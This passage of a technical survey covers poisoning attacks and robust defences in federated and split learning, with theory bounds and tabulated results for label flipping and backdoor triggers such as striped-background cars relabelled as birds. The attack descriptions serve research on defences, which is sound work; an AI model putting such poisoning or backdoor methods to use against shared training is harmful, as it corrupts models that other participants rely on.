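Blanchard and colleagues show that two malicious clients can defeat a rule that picks the update closest to all the others. One sends an extreme update, which drags the centre of all the updates far away, and the other sends an update at that centre, which is selected. Krum avoids this by leaving the farthest updates out of each update's score, but tolerating $f$ malicious clients among $n$ requires $n > 2f+2$. Five clients can therefore include at most one malicious client, and 20 can include at most eight. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) changes one step of Multi-Krum, a variant that averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, so that it tolerates any minority of malicious clients.

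A stricter condition of Krum's guarantee is that the true gradient must be long compared with the typical distance between it and an honest client's gradient. By the formula of Blanchard and colleagues, its length must be about 7 times that distance when 2 of 20 clients are malicious, and about 28 times when 8 are. Gradients shrink as a model approaches its best parameters, so the guarantee stops applying towards the end of training.

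### The error that remains when clients hold similar data

A malicious client can still move the median a little. If E had sent −100 for the first parameter, the median would have been 10 instead of 11. E can't push the median outside the range of the honest values, so the damage it can do depends on how much those values differ. If each honest client holds a random sample from the same source, the values differ less as the samples grow.

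Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, turned this into an error rate. For $N$ clients with $s$ examples each and a malicious share $\alpha$, the error of training with the trimmed mean is on the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{Ns}}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of parameters. Much the same two terms appeared in the bound of Konstantinov and colleagues, one for the harm that malicious clients do and one for ordinary sampling error. The harm is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$ because that is about the size of the random error in one honest client's gradient, and the attackers can shift the result by roughly a share $\alpha$ of it. With the median, there is an extra $1/s$, because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean even when nobody attacks. The error here is the distance between the learned parameters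 and the ideal ones, so it doesn't translate directly into accuracy.

With 100 clients, 1,000 examples each and 10% of clients malicious, the harm and the sampling error are both about 0.003. Raising the number of clients to 10,000 cuts the sampling error to 0.0003 but does not change the harm. If those 10,000 clients are phones with ten examples each, the harm rises to 0.03 and the median's extra term is 0.1, so the trimmed mean is the better choice in that case.

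Yin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on the trimmed mean's rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors when the loss is strongly convex (curving upwards everywhere, like a bowl). Robust aggregation can therefore reduce the damage from unlimited to roughly proportional to the malicious share, but no further.

To use the trimmed mean, the server must guess the malicious share, because it has to trim at least that share from each end. The share it trims replaces $\alpha$ in the bound, so trimming 40% when only 10% of clients are malicious makes the harm term at least four times as large. The median needs no such guess, but its theorem requires $\alpha$ plus a quantity larger than $\sqrt{d/N}$ to stay below one half, where $d$ is the number of parameters. This condition fails whenever the model has more parameters than there are clients.

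That excludes nearly every neural network, and even the simplest model that Yin and colleagues tested, which has about 7,850 parameters and 40 clients. The median worked well on it anyway. In these 2018 experiments, they spread MNIST evenly at random over the clients, and malicious clients relabelled every digit $y$ as $9-y$:

| Model | Malicious clients | Mean, no attack | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
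|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2 of 40 | 88.0% | 76.8% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Convolutional network | 1 of 10 | 94.3% | 77.3% | 87.4% | 90.7% |

With the plain mean, accuracy fell by 11 points when 5% of the data was poisoned and by 17 points when 10% was, far more than in most of the experiments described so far. Peng and colleagues later used the same relabelling on MNIST, also with one malicious client in ten, and their small network lost only 0.3 points on nearly IID data. Short training may explain the difference. Flipped labels slow training, and Yin and colleagues' convolutional network reached only 94.3% even without an attack, which is low for MNIST.

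### Why non-IID data makes robust aggregation harder

In the formula of Yin and colleagues, the harm shrinks as clients collect more data, because the honest clients' updates become more alike. With non-IID data, those updates still differ however much data the clients collect, so malicious clients can always shift the result. The term $\frac{M}{N}\zeta^2$ in the previous section's formula for the best achievable loss represents this effect, and it doesn't depend on the amount of data.

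*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) rates aggregation rules by a constant, $\kappa$. The squared distance between a rule's output and the honest average is at most $\kappa$ times the average squared distance of the honest updates from that average. For a slightly adapted Krum that tolerates any minority, $\kappa = 6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$. Farhadkhani and colleagues, in their 2024 work, use the corresponding value for the trimmed mean, $\frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$. With 20 clients, these formulas give:

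| Malicious clients | $\kappa$, trimmed mean | $\kappa$, adapted Krum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 8 |
| 6 | 7.9 | 10.5 |
| 8 | 36 | 18 |
| 9 | 149 | 33 |

These are upper limits, and a rule may do much better in practice. Both guarantees weaken sharply as the malicious share nears one half. Krum's constant doesn't fall to zero even when every client is honest, because Krum returns a single client's update and discards the others, which can lose a lot of useful information when the data is non-IID.

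The breakdown point, the malicious share at which no guarantee is possible, can also fall well below one half. Suppose a model has a parameter for a rare symptom that six of ten hospitals have never seen, so their gradients for this parameter are always zero. Of the other four, two send updates consistent with a correct value of $a$, and two send updates consistent with $-a$. If two of the ten hospitals are malicious, there is no way to tell from the updates which pair it is. Whatever value the server sets is wrong by at least $a$ in one of the two cases, and $a$ can be arbitrarily large. No aggregation rule can therefore limit the error, even though only 20% of the clients are malicious.

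The same construction works for other shares. Let $B^2$ be the average squared distance of the honest gradients from their own average, divided by the squared length of that average. In the hospital example $B^2 = 3$. In general, if the data allows a ratio as high as $B^2$, no algorithm can give a guarantee once the malicious share reaches

$$\frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

This fraction is the usual one half when $B=0$ and one fifth when $B^2=3$. Farhadkhani and colleagues can guarantee protection against any minority because they assume that the differences between honest gradients stay within a fixed bound for all parameter values. The hospitals' gradients violate this assumption because the differences between them grow without limit as the parameter moves away from $a$.

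### When the plain mean does better

Suppose nine honest clients report values for one parameter. Eight report 0, and the ninth, the only one with examples of a rare class, reports 9, so the honest average is 1. A tenth, malicious client reports $x$. The median is 0 whatever $x$ is, so it is always off by 1. The plain mean is off by $|x-1|/10$, which is less than 1 as long as $x$ lies between −9 and 11. If flipping labels can't push $x$ outside that range, the mean is more accurate than the median.

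Peng and colleagues generalised this. Let $A$ be the largest distance between a malicious client's gradient and the honest average, and let $\xi$ be the same distance for the honest clients. With a malicious share $\alpha$, the mean of all the gradients is the honest average moved a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the malicious average, so it is off by at most $\alpha A$. A robust rule is off by at most $\rho\,\xi$, where $\rho$ depends on the rule and can't be lower than $\alpha/(1-2\alpha)$ or 1, whichever is smaller. The mean therefore has the better guarantee when

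$$\alpha A < \rho\,\xi$$

On IID data the honest gradients are nearly equal, so $\xi$ is small and the robust rule has the advantage. When each client holds a single class, the honest gradients differ from one another about as much as they differ from the poisoned ones. For softmax regression, Peng and colleagues proved that $A$ is then at most of the same order as $\xi$, if the inputs are non-negative and of similar size across clients.

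Their theorems do not require a convex loss. They assume that gradients change smoothly and have limited noise, and that $A$ and $\xi$ are finite. The error they bound is the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient, averaged over training. No algorithm that treats all clients alike can guarantee an error below the order of $\alpha^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)$. When $A$ and $\xi$ are of the same order, the upper bounds for the different rules are, up to constants:

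| Rule | Error bound | Relative to the mean at $\alpha=0.1$ | At $\alpha=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\alpha^2\xi^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | $\alpha^2\xi^2/(1-2\alpha)^2$ | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| FABA (removes the updates farthest from the average) | $\alpha^2\xi^2/(1-3\alpha)^2$ | 2.0 | 100 |
| Centred clipping (shortens updates far from a reference point) | $\alpha\xi^2$ | 10 | 3.3 |

The mean matches the lower limit, so it is close to the best possible in this setting. But the table compares guarantees, and a rule with a weaker guarantee doesn't necessarily perform worse. At small malicious shares, the trimmed mean and FABA also match the lower limit, apart from constants. The claim in the paper's title therefore depends a good deal on the experiments.

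Farhadkhani and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. The best possible guarantee is the same whether attackers poison data or send arbitrary updates, so they argue that protection against Byzantine clients isn't overkill even when attackers can only poison data. Their work is theoretical and assumes that the squared length of the gradient is at least a constant multiple of the loss above its minimum (the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality), so training can't get stuck at a poor solution. In their method, each client sends a running average of its gradients and the server takes the trimmed mean. If honest clients may also hold some bad examples, each client first trims the gradients of its own examples.

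They also found that the number of rounds needed to average out the noise in the gradients is proportional to $(1+f)/n$. With 4 malicious clients out of 20, that is about five times as many rounds as with none.

The two papers are consistent because they assume attackers with different powers. Farhadkhani and colleagues let a malicious client replace its data with anything, including inputs with enormous values, so $A$ has no limit and the plain mean has no guarantee. Peng and colleagues let the attacker change only the labels, and ordinary inputs keep $A$ small. The two lower limits are also closer than they appear. One is proportional to $\alpha\zeta^2$ and the other to $\alpha^2\xi^2$, but $\zeta^2$ is an average over honest clients while $\xi$ is a maximum. If a small share $\alpha$ of the honest clients is at distance $\xi$ and the others agree, then $\zeta^2$ is roughly $\alpha\xi^2$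 and the limits coincide.

Peng and colleagues tested the rules on MNIST with ten clients, one of them malicious. They varied how unevenly the digits were spread and what fraction of its labels the malicious client flipped. They also included LFighter, a defence designed for label flipping, which groups the clients' last-layer gradients into clusters and discards the smaller, denser one. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

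| Spread of the digits | Labels flipped | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly uneven | 0% | 94.4 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| Mildly uneven | 100% | 94.2 | 94.0 | 94.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| Strongly uneven | 0% | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| Strongly uneven | 40% | 94.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 89.4 |
| Strongly uneven | 100% | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
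| Extremely uneven | 0% | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| Extremely uneven | 100% | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

The mean came first in 15 of the 30 settings that included an attack. It did better as the data became more uneven and worse as the client flipped more labels, as the theory predicts. In some settings it did much worse than other methods. For example, it scored 11 points lower than LFighter on strongly uneven data with every label flipped.

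Without an attack, the trimmed mean scored 14.5 points lower than the plain mean on extremely uneven data. On strongly uneven data, LFighter did better when the malicious client flipped all its labels than when it flipped none. This is probably because these rules always remove something, and if no client stands out as malicious, they remove honest clients with unusual data.

In their most extreme test, Peng and colleagues gave each client all the examples of one class. The mean did best of the aggregation rules, and the trimmed mean failed on CIFAR-10. Every rule fell well short of the accuracy without an attack, because the malicious client held the only examples of its class.

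### Defences at higher malicious shares

One malicious client in ten is a mild test. Rahman and colleagues, whose results for plain averaging appear earlier, tested up to 40% malicious clients and compared their own defence, AntiFLipper, with six baselines, including plain averaging. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 when 8 of 20 clients flip all their labels. The exclusion counts are averages over three runs on moderately non-IID data. A dash means that the method excludes no clients outright.

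| Method | Accuracy, moderately non-IID | Accuracy, IID | Malicious clients excluded (of 8) | Honest clients excluded (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 44.2% | 42.1% | — | — |
| Median | 57.9% | 62.9% | — | — |
| FLAME | 56.9% | 71.1% | 3.3 | 2 |
| LFighter | 59.0% | 73.2% | 3.7 | 1 |
| Multi-Krum | 60.8% | 72.9% | 6 | 4 |
| FLTrust | 69.2% | 63.1% | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| AntiFLipper | 72.0% | 73.3% | 8 | 0 |

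(FLAME clusters whole models and then clips them and adds noise. FLTrust compares each update with that of a model the server trains on 100 clean examples.)

Here every robust method beat the plain mean by at least 12 points. That fits the theory of Peng and colleagues, because the data was only moderately uneven and the attackers flipped all their labels. The gap was even larger on MNIST with 40 of 100 clients swapping digits in pairs. Accuracy was 49.8% with the plain mean and 97.6% with the median, so a very simple rule removed most of the confusion between paired digits.

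On CIFAR-10, non-IID data hurt the rules that compare updates with one another. Multi-Krum's accuracy was 12 points lower than with IID data, and its standard deviation rose from 0.3 to 15.8 points. Honest updates varied so much that Multi-Krum removed 4 honest clients on average and left 2 malicious ones in.

In AntiFLipper, each client tests the current global model on its own data and reports how many examples of each class the model got right. The server pools these reports to estimate the model's accuracy on each class, then calculates the accuracy it expects for each client given that client's mix of classes. A client with flipped labels reports lower accuracy than expected, because the model's correct answers disagree with its labels. The server also compares the direction of each client's last-layer update with the median. It lowers its trust in suspicious clients over several rounds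 and eventually excludes them.

In a test on strongly non-IID data with no attackers, a version of AntiFLipper that used raw accuracy reports, without correcting for class mix, excluded 18.3 of the 20 honest clients on average, and the model's accuracy fell to 16.3%. With the correction, AntiFLipper excluded none.

With AntiFLipper, accuracy barely depends on the malicious share:

| Malicious clients | Plain averaging | AntiFLipper |
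|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.3% | 74.1% |
| 30% | 61.0% | 72.4% |
| 40% | 44.2% | 72.0% |

The remaining loss of about 2 points may be due to having less training data, since excluding a client also removes its images.

AntiFLipper's perfect record at 40% partly reflects its limit on exclusions. It never excludes more than 40% of clients, so once it had removed all eight attackers, it could not remove any honest clients. At lower malicious shares, where the limit left room for mistakes, it excluded up to 14% of the honest clients on average. The strongest baseline is also somewhat unreliable. The FLTrust version that reached 69.2% had numerical failures in all three runs, and a corrected version reached only 57.8%.

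When attackers flipped only some of their labels, plain averaging scored slightly higher than AntiFLipper, with 71.9% against 71.3% when half the labels were flipped and 73.6% against 72.1% when a quarter were. AntiFLipper still found every attacker, but excluding them also discarded their correctly labelled images.

Strongly non-IID data remains the hardest case. With 40% of clients malicious, plain averaging reached 43.8% accuracy, ahead of LFighter at 41.6% and FLTrust at 39.3%. AntiFLipper reached 49.1% and found 23 of the 24 attackers across three runs, though its accuracy varied widely (standard deviation 11.9 points). It lost this advantage when the attackers also falsified their reports by testing the model on their original, correct labels. It then found only 1 of the 24, and its accuracy fell to 43.1%. When a few attackers hold most of a class, their reports largely determine the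 accuracy the server expects for that class, so they no longer stand out. The check on update directions didn't help either, because the honest clients' updates already pointed in very different directions.

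## How poison travels when clients train in turn in split learning

Robust aggregation compares updates that clients compute from the same starting model. Split learning (SL) never produces such updates, because each client starts from the model that the previous client left. It also has no averaging step to weaken a malicious client's changes to the model before the next client receives them.

If a client flips its labels, the misleading gradients change both the client's first layers and the server's layers. The next client loads the altered first layers and trains them together with the altered server layers.

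An FL server that spots a bad update can drop it and average the rest. Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSplit*, explain why removing a bad update is harder in SL. If the server detects a malicious update only at the end of a round, it also has to discard the work of every client that trained after the malicious one. Comparing updates to find outliers also works poorly, since two clients with identical data would produce different updates if they started from different models.

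But later honest clients can also repair the damage. Gupta and Raskar's proof that SL matches ordinary training on one machine still holds when some labels are wrong. The model trains on the same poisoned examples as in central training, but in one block rather than mixed with the rest. The remaining harm depends on the length of the block and how much training honest clients do after it.

### A toy model of taking turns

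The following model is only an illustration. It has one parameter, $z$, and each client has a value $o$ that would suit its own data best. A client's turn moves the parameter a fraction $a$ of the way towards that value:

$$z_{\text{new}} = (1-a)\,z_{\text{old}} + a\,o$$

The latest client has a weight of $a$ in the result. Every later turn multiplies that weight by $1-a$, so a client that trained $j$ turns earlier has a weight of

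$$a(1-a)^j$$

The value of $a$ grows with the length of a turn. If each gradient step closes 1% of the remaining distance, a turn of $E$ steps gives $a = 1-0.99^E$. So $a$ is 0.01 for one step, about 0.1 for ten steps and 0.5 for 69. The table shows the weights when ten clients train in the same order for many rounds.

| Place in the round | $a=0.01$ | $a=0.1$ | $a=0.5$ | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
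| Last | 10.5% | 15.4% | 50.0% | 10% |
| Ninth | 10.4% | 13.8% | 25.0% | 10% |
| Sixth | 10.0% | 10.1% | 3.1% | 10% |
| First | 9.6% | 5.9% | 0.1% | 10% |

Under FedAvg, ten clients with equal data each have a weight of one tenth, however long they train. SL weights them nearly equally if turns are very short, but with long turns the last client has as much weight as the other nine combined.

If the order changes at random every round, each client is equally likely to train at any position, and its average weight is again a tenth. Malicious clients therefore have the same average influence as under FedAvg. Unlike under FedAvg, though, the model swings, and its final state depends on which client trained last.

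Suppose eight honest clients have $o=1$, two malicious clients have $o=-1$, and the model answers correctly whenever $z$ is positive. FedAvg settles at $z=0.6$ and always answers correctly. When clients train in turn with $a=0.5$, $z$ also averages 0.6, but it ends a round at about 0.99 if the malicious clients trained first and at about −0.5 if they trained last. A round ends with $z$ negative whenever the last client is malicious, which happens in a fifth of rounds.

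In this model, plain averaging gives the right answer as long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious. With long turns, the share of rounds that end on the wrong answer equals the share of clients that are malicious, so even one malicious client lowers accuracy averaged over many rounds. With $a=0.1$, two malicious clients out of ten never have more than 29% of the weight, so the answer stays right.

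The position of malicious clients relative to one another also matters. With $a=0.5$, two malicious clients that train last have 75% of the weight between them. Shabbir and colleagues warn that colluding clients can exploit sequential training, and one way would be to arrange to train back to back near the end.

In real networks, unlike in the toy model, $a$ isn't constant. Flipped labels produce large gradients in a good model, so they can move it a long way in one turn. The next honest client's correct labels can then move it back quickly too. Both damage and repair can therefore be faster than in the toy model.

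### Training order without an attacker

If the last client to train has more influence on the model, the model should work better on that client's data even when every client is honest. Madaan, Gawali and colleagues (2021), in *Vulnerability Due to Training Order in Split Learning*, tested this with a model that classified chest X-rays by whether they suggested tuberculosis. The X-rays came from three private hospitals (A, B and C) and two public collections (D and E), and each source acted as one client. The researchers trained the model once with a given client first in every round and once with it last.

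The table shows the model's area under the precision-recall curve on that client's own test images. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.1 on these images.

| Client | SL, client trains first | SL, client trains last | FL, either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| D | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| E | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

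Every client did better when it trained last. Averaged over three performance measures, a client's score was 31% lower in relative terms when it trained first. The largest gap was 78%, in Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the true labels beyond chance. (The text attributes this gap to client A, but the results table shows it was client B's.) In FL, the order made no difference, and for four of the five clients the FL score lay between the two SL scores.

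The gap grew as more clients took part. With two clients, A's kappa was 20% lower when A trained first than when it trained last, and with five it was 63% lower. This agrees with the toy model, in which each additional client shrinks the first client's weight.

The clients in this experiment did not pass their first and last layers to each other, so the recency effect travelled only through the server's layers. In ordinary SL, the client-side layers also pass from one client to the next, so the effect can travel through them too. Madaan and colleagues give a single score for each order, with no measure of the variation between runs, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain, but their direction is the same for all five clients on all three measures.

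To counter the order effect, *Comparison of Privacy-Preserving Distributed Deep Learning Methods in Healthcare* (2020) introduced a variant called SplitFedv3, in which each client keeps its own first layers and the server averages the later ones. This variant removed the effect in the X-ray experiment.

*Data Heterogeneity and Forgotten Labels in Split Federated Learning* (Tirana, Tsigkari and colleagues, 2025) repeats the finding with many more runs. It studies version 2 of SplitFed, in which the server trains its layers on each client's smashed data in turn. Ten clients each held mostly one class of CIFAR-10. The model was consistently most accurate on the classes that the server processed last. Overall accuracy after 100 rounds was 43%, compared with 80% on IID data. FL reached 54% on the same non-IID data.

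Two of their other results bear on poisoning. First, when they moved the cut layer deeper on this data, accuracy rose and the gap between classes narrowed. A deeper cut leaves fewer layers to train in turn and more to average, so this result supports the idea that sequential training causes much of the problem. Second, accuracy fell when clients with the same main class trained back to back. A large network reached 21% with ten such clients in a row and 36% when the main class changed after every client. Malicious clients that share a goal might similarly do more damage when they train in a row than when they are spread out, though nobody appears to have tested this.

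A client with flipped labels is an extreme case of a client with unusual data. The X-ray results suggest that the model would fit the wrong labels best if that client trained last, and that honest clients would largely overwrite the labels' effect if it trained first.

### Malicious clients in plain split learning

*Pigeon-SL* (Park, Quek and Seo, 2025) measured accuracy round by round in plain SL with malicious clients. On MNIST, 1, 3 or 5 of the 12 clients were malicious (8%, 25% or 42%), and each client had 5,000 images. On CIFAR-10, 1, 4 or 9 of the 20 clients were malicious (5%, 20% or 45%), and each client had 2,500 images. All clients drew their data from the same distribution, and each turn was about one pass over a client's images.

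The malicious clients attacked in one of three ways:

- **Label flipping.** The client shifts every label by three places, so a 2 becomes a 5. This is the only data poisoning of the three, and it misleads the server's layers and the client's layers together.
- **Altered activations.** The client replaces 90% of its smashed data with random noise and keeps the correct labels. The server's layers then learn to find digits or animals in noise.
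- **Altered gradients.** The client reverses the gradient that it gets back from the server, so its own layers move in the direction that increases the loss. The server computes its own update before this happens, so the damage starts on the client's side.

On MNIST with three malicious clients, the accuracy of plain SL fluctuated strongly from round to round under label flipping and altered gradients. The toy model predicts such swings if malicious clients take their turns at different points in different rounds. Altered activations did less harm on MNIST, and plain SL still learned quickly, but on CIFAR-10 with four malicious clients they stopped it from learning at all.

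The position of the cut layer may explain part of that difference. In the MNIST network, the server held only the output layer, which has 330 parameters, so the noise had few server parameters to damage. In the CIFAR-10 network, the server held three layers with about 42,000 parameters. However, the two tasks also differ in difficulty, and the experiment did not vary the cut position on its own.

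Accuracy was generally lower and training slower with more malicious clients. Park and colleagues show accuracy as curves without giving final figures, so it is hard to calculate the accuracy drop for each malicious share. When comparing shares, they smoothed the curves over 10 or 20 rounds, which makes the averages easier to compare but hides the swings. The swings matter because the final model has the accuracy of the round where training stops, not the average.

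### A defence that needs one honest group

Pigeon-SL takes its name from the pigeonhole principle. If at most $N$ clients are malicious and the server divides the clients into $N+1$ groups, at least one group must be entirely honest. A round then works like this:

1. The server divides the clients at random into $N+1$ groups of equal size.
2. Every group starts from the same model and trains its own copy with plain SL.
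3. The server measures the loss of each copy on a shared set of 3,000 clean examples.
4. It keeps the copy with the lowest loss, discards the others and forms new groups for the next round.

With 12 clients, up to three of them malicious, there are four groups of three, so at least one group is entirely honest. The winning group can still include a malicious client, but only if that group's model did at least as well on the clean examples as any honest group's model.

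A malicious client at the end of a group could let the server test good layers and then pass bad ones to the next round. To prevent this, the first client of every new group runs the shared examples through the layers it has received and sends the results to the server. At least one of these clients is honest, so the server can detect that the layers have changed and go back to another group's model.

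The drawback is that Pigeon-SL discards most of each round's training. Pigeon-SL+, a faster version, trains the winning group $N$ more times, so that the surviving model has had as many client turns as in plain SL. The table shows how much computing clients do per round relative to plain SL, calculated from Park and colleagues' formulas and data set sizes.

| Clients | Malicious clients tolerated | Groups | Pigeon-SL | Pigeon-SL+ |
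|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 2 of 6 | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 | 3 | 4 of 3 | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 12 | 5 | 6 of 2 | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 20 | 1 | 2 of 10 | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 20 | 4 | 5 of 4 | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 20 | 9 | 10 of 2 | 2.2 times | 3.1 times |

Basic Pigeon-SL's lower resource use is a little misleading. With nine malicious clients among 20, it keeps the results of only two client turns per round, compared with 20 in plain SL, so it needs many more rounds.

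Both versions trained more stably than plain SL under label flipping and altered gradients on MNIST, and both learned on CIFAR-10, where plain SL failed. In principle, the method could tolerate a malicious majority, which no robust aggregation rule can do from the updates alone, because the clean examples give the server independent evidence about which model is right.

They are also its main weakness. The server needs a clean data set that represents everyone's data, and many federations use SL because they can't collect one. If the clients' data is non-IID, a group of two or three honest clients may train a model skewed toward their own data, and the recency effect would make this worse. The server must also guess $N$. Guessing too low removes the guarantee, and guessing too high wastes training. A backdoor could also pass the server's check, since a backdoored model is meant to do well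 on clean examples.

### Backdoors and the poisoned fraction

Honest clients can undo label flipping because they hold correctly labelled examples of the same classes. They usually have no images with a backdoor's trigger, so the backdoor can survive many turns by honest clients. In the toy model, $a$ is close to zero for honest clients on the parameter that controls the backdoor.

Rieger and colleagues tested poisoning in U-shaped SL, mostly with 10 clients, two of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, the malicious clients trained the model to classify cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. Without a defence, the model classified 59% of such images as birds, and its ordinary accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points. In a separate test, repeated for every pair of classes, the malicious clients tried to swap the two classes' labels. On average, the model gave the swapped label for 22.7%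 of the images in those classes, compared with 3.4% without an attack. The researchers attribute the lower success of the swap to the honest clients' clean examples of both classes.

They also varied the poisoned fraction in the striped-car attack. The pooled shares below assume that the clients hold equal amounts of data.

| Poisoned fraction | Pooled poisoned share | Ordinary accuracy | Backdoor success |
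|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 69.3% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 68.4% | 85.3% |
| 50% | 10% | 67.9% | 88.7% |
| 75% | 15% | 66.6% | 59.3% |
| 100% | 20% | 51.0% | 24.0% |

Ordinary accuracy fell by only 2.7 points as the poisoned fraction rose to 75%, then by another 15.6 points at 100%. A malicious client that poisons 75% of its data still has clean examples of other classes, which help preserve the model's accuracy on those classes during that client's turn. At 100%, every example in the turn trains the model to answer "bird". The backdoor became less effective at high fractions. Rieger and colleagues suggest that the one-sided data caused changes that honest clients could easily reverse, although ordinary accuracy did not recover fully.

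No published label-flipping study appears to vary the poisoned fraction in plain sequential SL. In Park and colleagues' experiments, malicious clients always flipped all their labels. According to *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), label-flipping attacks on split models are often copied directly from FL and make no use of the split. Much of the evidence on label flipping in split models comes from SplitFed, the parallel hybrid that Zahir-Ismail and Shukla studied. *SecureSplit* (2026) deals with backdoors in a different form of SL, in which clients hold different features of the same examples, so it doesn't show what happens when clients take turns.

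A backdoor can reduce accuracy much more than it did in the striped-car experiment. *ZORRO* (Sheybani, Rieger et al., 2025) tested six data sets in U-shaped SL, again with 20% of clients malicious. The malicious clients normally poisoned 75% of their data, but 50% for Forest Cover, a set of tree observations from a national forest in Colorado.

| Data | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Backdoor success |
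|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.7% | 84.7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.6% | 70.6% | 93% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.4% | 58.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.0% | 100% |
| MNIST | 99.3% | 67.7% | 100% |
| Forest Cover | 99.8% | 45.4% | 87% |

The accuracy losses on MNIST and Forest Cover are strangely large for a backdoor attack, and both tasks are easy without an attack. The figures are averages over three runs with randomly placed malicious clients. Two MNIST runs at 99% and one at 5% would give the reported average, and a run could fail that badly if a malicious client trained last. Without results for the individual runs, this is only a guess.

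The results also vary between computers. The same default CIFAR-10 experiment gave a backdoor success rate of 93% on one server and 80% on another, a difference the researchers attributed to different software versions. Differences of a few percentage points between individual settings therefore mean little.

A clearer pattern appears when the clients' data is more uneven. In the next experiment, also on CIFAR-10, each client drew part of its data from all classes and the rest from a single class. The baseline is an ideal defence that always correctly identifies and discards the poisoned models.

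| Share drawn from all classes | Accuracy, ideal defence | Accuracy, no defence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 74.6% | 73.2% | 1.3 points |
| 80% | 73.8% | 71.0% | 2.8 points |
| 60% | 65.5% | 55.7% | 9.8 points |
| 40% | 36.2% | 17.9% | 18.4 points |

With the same share of malicious clients and the same poisoned fraction, the attack barely lowers accuracy on IID data but cuts it roughly in half on the most uneven data. This is probably because each honest client mainly restores its own class, so several must train before the whole model recovers. The backdoor is also less reliable on uneven data, with a success rate of 58% at the bottom of the table and 89% at the top.

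### Going back to an earlier model

Since one poisoned turn affects every turn after it, a defence for SL has to act before the next client starts. SafeSplit, by Rieger and colleagues, does this on the server. After each turn, the server stores a copy of its own layers and compares the latest copies in two ways. It uses the low-frequency part of a cosine transform to compare the broad pattern of the changes, and it measures how sharply the layers changed direction. If the newest copy is among roughly the most typical half on both measures, training continues from it. Otherwise, the server returns to the most recent copy that passes, and the next client continues from the matching client-side layers.

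The server doesn't ban a client whose turn it rejects, so an honest client with unusual data gets another chance in the next round. The method assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. Rieger and colleagues tested malicious shares from 10% to 40%, and the striped-car backdoor had a success rate of 0% at every share.

In U-shaped SL, the server sees only the middle of the network, so an attacker might try to hide the backdoor in the last layers, which the clients hold. Rieger and colleagues tried this by training the server's layers on clean data only, and the backdoor failed even without a defence. The clients held only about 15,000 of this network's 11.2 million parameters, so the poison probably acted mainly through the server's layers. That may not be true where the clients hold most of the network, as in Park and colleagues' MNIST experiment.

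SafeSplit can lower ordinary accuracy, because returning to an earlier model also discards useful training. The defence lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 66.6% without an attack, and from 66.6% to 62.7% in the default striped-car attack. In other settings, it raised accuracy under attack. The gain was largest when the malicious clients poisoned all their data, from 51.0% to 64.5%. On a set of traffic-sign photographs, accuracy under attack rose from 58.0% to 63.7%.

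ZORRO moves the check to the clients. Each client passes on the three candidate models with the least suspicious changes, and the next client continues from the best of them. A malicious client could lie about its scores, so every client must supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it did the calculation correctly without revealing the model's parameters. On CIFAR-10, ZORRO reduced backdoor success from 93% to 4%, with accuracy 1.6 points below a model trained without an attack. It doesn't require most clients to be honest, but it needs at least one clean model to start from.

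Both defences look for the abrupt changes that a backdoor needs, and both were tested mainly on backdoors. Label flipping should also cause abrupt changes when the model is already good, and SafeSplit reduced the success of the label swap from 22.7% to 3.8%. Flipped labels may be harder to detect early in training, when every client's turn changes the model a lot.

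## Poisoned labels and inputs in split-federated learning

Split-federated learning (SplitFed) combines FL and SL. The fed server averages the clients' first layers, as in FL, while the main server trains the later layers on the smashed data and labels that clients send, as in SL. Poisoned data can therefore enter the model through either server, and a defence on one does not protect the other.

### How one wrong label reaches both halves of the model

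Let $c$ be the parameters of a client's layers, which turn an input $x$ into smashed data $z = g(x; c)$. Let $s$ be the parameters of the server's layers, which turn $z$ into an output $h(z; s)$. The main server compares this output with the label to get the loss $\ell$, and each example then produces two gradients:

$$\nabla_s \ell = \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial s}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h}, \qquad \nabla_c \ell = \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial c}\right)^{\top}\left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial z}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h}$$

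The main server uses one gradient to update its layers, and the client uses another to update its own. Both gradients contain $\partial \ell/\partial h$, the error signal at the output, which depends on the label. A wrong label makes this signal wrong, which affects the updates to both halves of the model. The client then sends its updated layers to the fed server.

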